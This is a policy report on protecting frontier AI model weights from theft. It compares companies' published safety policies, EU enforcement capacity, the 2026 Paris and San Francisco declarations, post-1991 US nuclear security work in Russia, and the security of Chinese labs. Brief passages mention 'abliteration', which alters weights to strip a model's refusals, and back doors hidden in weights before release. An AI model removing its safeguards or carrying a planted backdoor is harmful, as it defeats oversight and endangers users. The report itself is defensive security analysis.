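METR found 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, and the exception was Naver's. The table compares three developers based outside the United States with three leading American ones (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google):

| Does the policy include... | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | G42 (UAE) | Naver (South Korea) | Cohere (Canada) |
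|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability thresholds? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

G42's policy has all nine elements that METR looked for, so on paper it matches those of the leading American labs. G42 promises stronger safeguards for models that could help with biological threats or cyberattacks. The company depends on American chips, so it may have adopted the policy to reassure officials in Washington. European law is unlikely to be the main reason, since G42 has not signed the code.

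Cohere signed the code, but its policy covers fewer of the elements. The company promises to protect weights but sets no capability threshold at which that protection must increase. It lists risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which have less to do with model theft. Naver's policy addresses loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, but METR found no commitment to secure model weights. These gaps are less worrying if a company's models are well behind the frontier.

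American policies vary too. Nvidia's, for instance, has no capability thresholds either. METR's table records only whether a policy addresses a subject, so a vague promise and a detailed one both count as a yes. It also doesn't cover whether a company keeps its promises, or whether a host government could order it to hand over its weights.

No company based in the EU was among the 12, although Mistral AI had signed the code. European developers may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. A foreign government would still have little information for comparing their security with that of American labs.

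### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the whole Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

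If only 5 to 15 providers are subject to the strictest duties, a staff of 36 provides roughly two to seven people for each. The FATF reviews a whole country's financial system with a visiting team of about five. But the European staff must also evaluate biological, cyber and other risks, and few officials anywhere know how to test a data centre against a state attacker. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in verifying and controlling AI systems. The drafters advised the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits in California and offers technical experts pay that is unusually high for government.

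The code would still rely on self-assessment if the AI Office had more staff. The developer sets its own Security Goal, chooses the defences and judges whether they are sufficient. The office can demand more information, employees can report weak security through its new whistleblower tool, and outside reviewers may provide evidence. But the powers described above do not include a right to enter a data centre, so the office would struggle to check the guards and locks itself.

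Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can claim to have fixed a problem or replaced the model. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the code, and wants regulators to clarify what fixes they could require. For lab security, the AI Office could start by asking for an independent review of the sites where a developer stores its weights.

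Complaints about the burden are less convincing for the largest developers, most of which had already promised similar protections. The code also lets small companies submit less detailed reports. A low threshold could become a real burden for companies well behind the frontier, though the exemption for models weaker than an existing open model would free many of them from the security measures.

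### Military models and models that nobody sells

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The nuclear Amendment has a similar exclusion for military material. A model that a company also sells to civilians in Europe should remain covered, and securing its weights to comply with the Act also protects them from misuse by a foreign army. But a separate model for a defence ministry could fall outside the Act, even though a foreign state might want to steal it more than any commercial model.

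It is harder to say how the Act applies to models that a developer keeps for itself. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

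The Commission holds that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and its guidelines treat later versions from the same training run as one model. The early start makes good sense for security, because a model may be most valuable to a thief before its release. The duties should cover the months in which a developer tests a model that it later sells in Europe. Andrš argues that models a company never releases may also be subject to the Act.

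The Commission's case is weakest against a developer that trains a model solely for its own research, or sells it everywhere except Europe. A recall would have no effect on such a model, and a court might decide that the duties never applied. The developer could then leave the model less protected than its European products, even if it was the company's most capable model.

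## Allied declarations and British standard-setting in 2026

In November 2026, governments signed two declarations stating what the signatories intend to do. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which European officials can enforce with fines, the declarations carry no penalty. Nine governments and nine AI companies signed the first in Paris on November 9, and the United States and nine partner governments signed the second in San Francisco on November 15. Only Britain and Japan signed both. The Paris declaration calls for standards and outside evaluation but does not mention theft. The San Francisco declaration does address theft, though it sets no standard for AI labs.

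### Ten governments in San Francisco

The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to members' economic security. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after a June 2026 summit. Bean notes that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

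Fewer than half of these members signed the new declaration on November 15. The signatories were the United States and nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, which relays the Financial Times, lists only eight partners, omitting Singapore. But the State Department's photo caption, reproduced by Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, includes Singapore.

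Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) were outside the group of 18 that the United States trusted with closed model weights under the Diffusion Rule. A promise of better security from these five may matter more than one from Britain or Australia, which had already shown under AUKUS that they could protect American defence technology. The promise matters most from the UAE, to which the United States has approved large chip sales.

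### Does the declaration cover model weights?

The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include the software, knowledge, materials and components that AI supply chains need. Some of these could give someone a significant military or intelligence advantage if stolen. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and digital platforms.

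Model weights fit this definition well, though it does not name them. Weights are software in a broad sense, and a stolen model that is good at finding vulnerabilities would help an intelligence service. Algorithmic insights would count as knowledge. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes preventing leaks of sensitive technological knowledge as a central objective.

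A government could therefore treat the declaration as a promise to protect AI labs, but another could fulfil it by working only on ports and minerals.

So far the money has gone, or is meant to go, to supply chains. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama, with up to $50 million for a single award. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious cargo, and would speed up shipments that qualify as trusted. It might catch smuggled chips, but it would not address the theft of model weights,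 which can be sent over the internet.

The declaration also proposes five working groups:

1. policies that encourage innovation
2. the use of AI in important industries
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
5. the security and resilience of AI technology

Lab security would fit best in the fifth group. The first group could work against it, because Washington has criticised Europe's AI rules and wants Pax Silica to promote lighter ones. If officials in the first group come to see any mandatory security standard as a burden on innovation, those in the fifth will be able to propose little except advice.

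The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline consists of shared definitions and sets no minimum level of protection for labs. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology. That helps where a country has such a policy for AI labs, but even the United States has no binding standard for how developers protect their own weights.

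The declaration also does little about the risk from a host government. It concerns theft and "acquisition by hostile actors", a term the ten governments presumably would not apply to themselves. If an Emirati or Israeli agency ordered a data centre to hand over an American model, the United States could complain that this broke the spirit of the partnership but would have no agreed procedure for investigating.

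The agreement is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation that creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, so any specific measure will need a later decision.

### Europe's objections

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days of the ceremony. The Netherlands is particularly important to the supply chain because its company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, did not sign in San Francisco either. Canada, where Cohere is based, is not in Pax Silica.

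The EU joined Pax Silica in June, and the Commission confirmed at the time that the founding declaration was not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times. France, among the strongest sceptics, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on Euronews, explains the delay in November. Member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until November 11, and it did not get permission to sign in time. Some member states thought the definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure were too broad and asked for objective criteria. They feared that Washington would use vague terms to press its allies into new restrictions. They had some reason to worry, since the Diffusion Rule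 had put EU members in different groups less than two years earlier.

The Trump administration wanted to call AI "Super Intelligence", while the Commission was concerned about consistency with the AI Act. A footnote in the final text explains that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

Meeting the demand for objective criteria would also make the declaration more useful for lab security. No inspector can check whether a country protects its "sensitive technologies" until someone decides which models and sites the term covers. But clear criteria take time to negotiate, and the ten governments might not have agreed on them by November. 凤凰网 notes that the governments have no common control list yet.

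### China's response

The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese government responded the next day. Asked about the agreement, spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to ideological lines and exclusive groupings, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*. Mao did not say whether China would raise the matter when President Xi Jinping met Trump.

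The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was blunter. Its *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

This criticism has some force against the supply chain measures, which are meant to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it is weak against lab security, since guarding one's own models does not stop others from developing theirs. By putting both in one declaration, the United States made it easier for Beijing to dismiss them together. A separate security standard, open to any country that met it, would be harder to describe as a closed club.

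### The Paris Declaration

The text signed in Paris, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is mainly about dangerous behaviour and misuse of AI. Its signatories include companies as well as governments:

| | Paris, November 9 | San Francisco, November 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United States |
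| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None |
| Theft | Not mentioned | Part of the definition of sensitive technologies |
| Standard for developers | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | None |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, although all three had signed the White House accord in September. The United States did not sign either, so the government with the most power over the American signatories has not promised to hold them to the text.

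The commitments vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut the models down. On incidents, the signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems in general, but only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

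Several of these promises depend on security against theft. Developers need only be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes stolen copies, so a developer could keep every promise in the declaration and still lose a model that no one could switch off. The declaration also acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It discusses this in connection with open-weight models, but a thief could do the same to a stolen closed model.

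Two provisions could be extended to theft fairly easily. One concerns early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which ought to include a break-in at a lab. If a lab in London found a new tool for copying weights and reported it the same day, a lab in Tokyo could search its own systems before it was attacked. The other requires strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. Because the standards need only be "recognized", Norway could accept a British standard without writing its own, which would be a small step towards mutual recognition.

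Norway and Finland, which had launched their own AI initiative, both signed in Paris. Both were also among the Diffusion Rule's 18 partners, but neither is home to a leading developer. Countries like these are more likely to host other countries' models, so they have a practical interest in a standard that sets out what a developer will expect.

### Britain's offer to write standards

Of the countries that signed both declarations, Britain has been the most active. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker global principles and standards for AI. After the Paris meeting, Britain still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

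Britain has some advantages as a broker. It works closely with American intelligence, it was one of the few countries to sign both declarations, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It has also helped set an AI security standard before. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and within months ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification. The specification sets baseline requirements for AI systems in general and was not written to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier model, but the same route could work for a stricter standard.

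The G20 would find it hard to agree on protection against spies, because it works by consensus and its members include China and Russia, the governments that American labs worry about most. Its members could agree more easily on protection against criminals, since no government wants a gang to have a powerful hacking model. Britain might therefore aim in the G20 for something like SL3 on RAND's scale and leave SL4, which is meant to stop ordinary state operations, to a smaller group of allies.

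In October the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, set out practices that it wants to develop with industry. It did not seek to make them mandatory. Companies are more likely to share details of their defences with an institute that cannot punish them, and practices written with their engineers are more likely to work. But a company can drop a practice when it becomes expensive, and outside pressure is most needed at the expensive step from SL3 to SL4.

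The institute is also better placed to judge a model's behaviour than a data centre's security. Other British bodies specialise in security, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical and personnel security. A British standard against theft would need their expertise from the start.

### Practical cooperation between Britain and America

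In June 2026, RAND and Oxford researchers released an interim study on the narrower question of how the United States and Britain could work together on AI security. It is organised around five security domains and covers shared threat intelligence and joint exercises. Both are more practical than anything in the November declarations, and the two governments can start them without waiting for the G20.

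The two countries' intelligence agencies already share a great deal. Getting a warning to the people who run a lab's defences is harder, because many of them have no security clearance and so cannot read classified alerts. Officials could remove the sources from a warning and pass on only the technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses and tools the attackers use.

Experts disagree about what the higher levels of RAND's scale require, and joint exercises could also help with this problem. Suppose a British team plays the part of a state attacker against a site in California, and an American team does the same against a site in London with the same time and budget. If one team copies a dummy model in three days and the other fails after three months, the governments will have learned something they could not learn by comparing their written rules. They would still need to run several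 exercises, since a single result may depend on luck or one team's skill.

Such exercises would show the visiting team where a lab is weak, the same objection that American agencies raised to foreign inspectors at nuclear sites. Close allies can probably accept this more easily than most countries, particularly if each team reports only to the site and the two governments. Extending the exercises to all ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration would be much harder.

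### What declarations can achieve

The strongest argument for declarations is speed. Governments signed the San Francisco text less than a year after Pax Silica began, while the nuclear Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. A declaration also needs no vote in parliament, and a government can sign one before it has decided what its own law should require. Companies can sign alongside governments, as they did in Paris, which a treaty would not normally allow.

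A few earlier declarations had real effects. In September 2009, G20 leaders asked the FATF to publish a list of high-risk jurisdictions by February 2010, and it did. That non-binding request helped create the public lists that now influence banks around the world. It worked because the leaders could give a task and a deadline to a body that already had a standard, reviewers and a method, but no such body exists for lab security.

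AI companies have a more mixed record. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to invest in safeguards for unreleased model weights, including against insiders. The Paris Declaration cites these commitments as groundwork, although they address theft more directly than it does. G42, Cohere and Naver signed the commitments and later published policies. But Naver's policy lacks a commitment to secure weights, and Mistral AI, another signatory, was missing from METR's comparison of published policies.

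It is hard to know how much the promise contributed to the good part of this record. Anthropic had a policy before the summit, and G42 had its own reasons to reassure the US government. But the promise did let outsiders find gaps by comparing what each company had signed with what it later published. The San Francisco Declaration does not allow even this comparison, because it does not call on anyone to publish anything.

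### From promises to duties

The signatories could fix much of this without a treaty. The working group on security could start by deciding which models need protection and listing the sites that hold them, in confidence if necessary. Each government could then make a pledge that others can check, for example:

> By the end of 2027, an outside assessor will have tested whether each site in our country that holds a covered model meets SL3, and we will publish the share that passed.

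If a country had eight such sites and six passed, it would report 75%. It would not have to name the two that failed, so a thief would learn little, but other governments would know that some sites still needed better security. The governments would also need a common test method, or a country could raise its score by choosing a lenient assessor.

Britain's G20 presidency gives governments a deadline, the leaders' meeting in 2027. Several countries hurried to ratify the nuclear Amendment before the last Nuclear Security Summit closed, and governments may similarly want something to announce at the G20 meeting. More meetings would have to follow, because the nuclear ratifications slowed once the summits stopped.

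Even a pledge with a deadline has no penalty for missing it. The United States could add an incentive by giving faster chip licences to data centres that pass, much as the planned Panama system would speed up trusted cargo. A site that failed would wait longer for its next chips, so its owner would have a financial reason to fix the problem. American officials could probably do this within the existing licensing system.

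A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica, according to Bureaucracy Times, but the proposal is not yet law. Congress could eventually require regular assessments of lab security in each Pax Silica country, as it did with export controls for AUKUS. It would first have to choose a standard, and the partners would reasonably ask whether American labs must meet it too.

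## Securing a rival: Russian nuclear sites after 1991 and Chinese AI labs now

The San Francisco Declaration is an agreement among friendly governments. China develops the strongest models outside the United States and is unlikely to join a security scheme that Washington leads. But a criminal could use a stolen Chinese model against American targets as easily as a stolen American one. The United States faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Over the next two decades, it paid for fences, cameras and alarms around its former enemy's nuclear weapons and bomb material.

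### Fences for a former enemy

Congress authorised the work in 1991 through a programme named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Russia had inherited an estimated 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, heavy surveillance of staff and severe punishment. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) explains that the upheaval after 1991 exposed gaps in this system, especially in its protection against insiders.

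The Defense Department concentrated on warhead storage, and the Energy Department handled bomb material. After the Russian Navy asked for help in 1998, the Energy Department also began securing its warheads. Specialists from American nuclear laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia did much of the planning. Scientists on the two sides already knew one another because the heads of their weapons laboratories had exchanged visits in early 1992.

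Teams usually worked on each site in two rounds. In the first, they bricked up windows, strengthened doors, sealed containers and made sure nobody handled material alone. In the second, they added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory, which also made theft by staff harder. At a warhead site, the first round cost about $1 million and the second about $10 million.

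The total cost depends on which work is counted. GAO reported in 2020 that the Energy Department had spent more than $1 billion securing Russian bomb material. The Moscow Times' *nuclear disarmament programs end draws near* gives a Russian Foreign Ministry figure of about $5 billion for the whole Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia since 1992, a total that includes dismantling submarines and destroying chemical weapons.

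By April 2007 American teams had improved security at all 50 Russian Navy nuclear sites, 11 Strategic Rocket Forces sites and more than 175 other buildings, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2007), the Energy Department agency that runs this work. Some of those buildings had received only the first round of improvements. In October 2007 the agency put the cost of improving 25 rocket-force sites at about $150 million, or $6 million each (NNSA 2007).

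### How the Americans got in

Russia wanted the money and equipment but did not want Americans in its most secret buildings. Progress in the early years varied enormously, as GAO's 2003 figures show:

| Type of site | Progress by about January 2003 | American access |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with civilian material or naval fuel | Work finished at 85 of 110 | Generally good |
| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | Work finished at 14 of 133 | None at 98 of them |
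| Navy warhead sites | First round finished at 33 of 36 | Good |
| Defence Ministry warhead storage | About a third of the fencing installed, by the ministry's own account | None |
| Sites with dangerous pathogens | Some upgrades at 2 of 49 | Often refused |
| Chemical weapons stores | Work well advanced at 2 of 7 | Good |

Secrecy explains much of this pattern, but not all of it. Chemical weapons were secret too, yet access was good because Russia had already declared its stockpile and let international inspectors visit. The Health Ministry kept Americans out of five pathogen sites. American officials believed the ministry feared that accepting help would mean admitting the sites had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI lab that its government has declared would probably be easier to help than one whose existence is secret.

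The two sides tried several ways around the problem. The simplest was to pay only for work that Americans could confirm. The Energy Department tightened its policy after spending about $1 million on a building in the closed city of Snezhinsk that its staff had never been allowed to enter. The Defense Department delivered 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations that the Russians would not identify. Installation cost about $1 million per kilometre. The Russian Defence Ministry could not afford that, and the Americans refused to pay without seeing the sites, so most of the fencing went unused for years.

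For another part of a building in Snezhinsk, Russian staff supplied video and photographs, which the Americans used to look for weaknesses. This allowed some work to go ahead, though it revealed less than a visit. A photograph can show that a camera exists, for example, but not whether anyone watches the screen. By early 2003 the department had not used the method anywhere else.

Managed visits were another compromise. In RFE/RL's *When Russian Soldiers Toured U.S. Nuclear Missile Bases*, Moon, a former member of the American programme, recalls riding to Russian warhead stores for three hours or more in vans with blacked-out windows. The visitors could inspect a site without learning exactly where it was. At an American base, Marine guards drew their weapons and surrounded a Russian delegation after a mix-up over an identity card. Moon says the programme could no longer invite Russians to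 other American facilities after that.

The Americans also set up equipment at a training centre near Moscow, where both sides could test it without entering a real warhead store. At a plant in Novosibirsk, one new storage building replaced nine dilapidated ones. The Arms Control Association's *Consolidating Threat Reduction* argued that a few consolidated sites would have cost less and provided more security than improving most of the existing ones.

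The formal access agreement that the two governments signed in September 2001 was of limited help. It mainly settled who could visit, how often and for how long. In some cases it reduced access, and Russian officials cited it when they turned away GAO auditors. Attention from the two presidents may have helped more. In 2005 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin set a deadline of the end of 2008 for the upgrades, and Russia Matters credits their initiative with bringing more facilities into the programme. Even so, Russia never admitted the Americans to major facilities in three closed cities that produced material for weapons.

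The United States also imposed limits. From January 2003 it stopped helping most sites that supported deployed weapons, because better security might make Russia's nuclear forces more effective. That line was hard to draw for warheads and would be harder to draw for AI, because a lab can use the same model to write software for a shop and for an army.

### Why the work ended

By 2012 Russia had more money and was tired of being treated as an aid recipient. Its Foreign Ministry called the Nunn-Lugar agreement outdated, and it expired in June 2013. Some work continued under a narrower arrangement until Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions. In November 2014 Russia said it would approve no new projects for 2015, and in December it ended most of what remained.

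The break left much of the security work unfinished. The Arms Control Association reported that joint upgrades at eight sites of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, would not be completed with American money. The Exchange Monitor reported that upgrades in seven closed cities had been cancelled and work at 18 civilian facilities had stopped. At one site, the lost projects included a $1 million plan to move the guards closer to the material they protected.

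The programme almost entirely ended, though technical exchanges with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator continued and contributed to 11 regulations. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian expert, slightly overstates this by describing the programme as completely terminated. Congress barred the Energy Department from funding most new work in Russia, and by early 2020 no energy secretary had used the power to waive the ban.

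There is good evidence that the Russian sites became more secure. GAO compared American assessments of how well 25 sites could maintain their security systems. Between its 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Nobody can say how many thefts this prevented. After 2014 the Americans lost most of their knowledge of the sites, and experts told GAO that protection against insiders had probably remained weak.

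A steel fence at a nuclear site keeps working after two governments stop cooperating, although some of the early cameras were already obsolete by 2014. Security at an AI lab would deteriorate much faster. A Chinese lab that relied on American experts for software updates could be vulnerable within weeks of a diplomatic dispute, so any help would have to leave the lab able to maintain its own security.

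### Sharing the lock on a bomb

The United States had helped a nuclear rival even during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. Both countries would benefit if no rogue officer could start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

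Later American governments were more reluctant. The Clinton administration reportedly decided against sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s, and the Bush administration against sharing it with Pakistan after 2001. In both cases officials feared that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons. Modern locks sit deep inside a warhead, so explaining how to fit one means discussing how the warhead works. Pakistan also worried that an American-made lock might contain a hidden switch that disabled the bomb.

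Supporters of sharing replied that the danger of an unauthorised launch outweighed that of losing secrets. Opponents could add that help with locks rewards a country for building the bomb, and that a government with safer weapons may feel freer to keep them ready for use. The compromise was to share the idea and let the other country build its own device. This works quite well when the recipient has competent engineers, as China's AI companies do.

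### What outsiders know about Chinese labs

There is very little public evidence on how well Chinese labs protect their models. None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison of safety policies was Chinese. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, did sign the May 2024 commitments, which include protecting unreleased weights.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, appears to have been stricter with its staff than with its servers. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of the company's databases, which contained chat records and secret keys. Within months, press reports said that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' foreign travel, a precaution that few American labs take.

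Chinese guidance is more developed on dangerous capabilities. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, with a special tier for systems trained with around 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reports of serious incidents. These would be a useful basis for a security standard because they already identify the models most worth protecting, but they are not evidence that anyone guards the weights.

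American help could not protect a Chinese model from the Chinese government. A joint effort could guard only against criminals, disloyal staff and other countries' spies, and China probably worries most about American spies.

### Published weights limit what security can do

Anyone can download many of the strongest Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, all publish weights, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper noted in The Wire China in June 2026 that Chinese companies account for 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, although China blocks the site. American companies also publish weights, including those of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4.

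The best open models are now close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap was wider in cybersecurity.

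These figures show a limit on what lab security can achieve anywhere, including in America. A gang that fails to steal today's best closed model can download one about as good in roughly three months, or in six to seven months if it wants the model for hacking. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models and nothing else changed, the wait for a comparable general model would grow from three months to six.

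A few months still matter because defenders can use a closed model to find and fix software flaws before criminals have anything comparable. A lab's best internal models are also ahead of those it sells, so stealing one would give a thief a longer lead than Raschka's figure suggests. A thief could also take a training method that may never appear in an open release.

Security against tampering matters more for an open model than for a closed one. If an intruder hides a back door in the weights before a company publishes them, everyone who downloads the model gets the back door. A lab that gives its weights away therefore still needs to control who can change them, and to sign the finished files so that users can check that nobody has altered them since.

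Loke and Casper think open-weight models are the best place for the United States and China to begin working together. Anyone can download such a model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or let inspectors into its labs. They suggest a working group of technical and policy experts that could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models. If the two countries agreed on capabilities that no company should release in an open model, guarding the closed models that have them would be much more useful. But both governments regard open models as good for their economies, so they would probably accept only a narrow restriction.

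### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an October report from the news site AsiaOne. The Diffusion Rule made almost the same distinction between moving a model's weights and letting foreigners use it remotely.

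The draft would protect weights only indirectly. If a Chinese company needs a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, there will probably be fewer foreign copies to steal. An employee who sends such a model abroad might also face punishment under export law. But thieves would ignore the licence requirement, and the reported terms do not require guards, limits on outgoing data or outside audits. China could add such conditions to its licences, as the Diffusion Rule did.

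The draft also leaves most open releases alone. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Even a simplified licence could let officials stop a dangerous model before anyone could download it, but it is unclear whether they would use this power against a successful national company. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

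### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. That month, according to GCSP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Of everything the two governments have discussed, this protocol comes closest to lab security, since it would make little sense if terrorists could steal the models.

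The agreements that followed were more modest. When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

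The dialogue's next session was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, four days after the signing in San Francisco. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

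The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase appears in neither of the other two accounts, so it may only loosely describe the same talks.

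None of these accounts mentions a commitment to protect model weights. The political setting was not encouraging either. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

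### Should America want Chinese labs to be secure?

The argument for helping is much the same as it was for Russia. Bessent himself says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a Chinese lab builds a model that is too dangerous to publish, Americans will be safer if criminals and countries such as North Korea cannot steal it. And if Chinese spies copied an American model and kept it in a poorly guarded lab, a second thief could steal it from there.

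One of the three main objections is that better security helps a competitor by protecting the methods behind its models. This is true, but Chinese companies already publish many of their methods along with their weights. Strict security would also slow their research, as it does in America.

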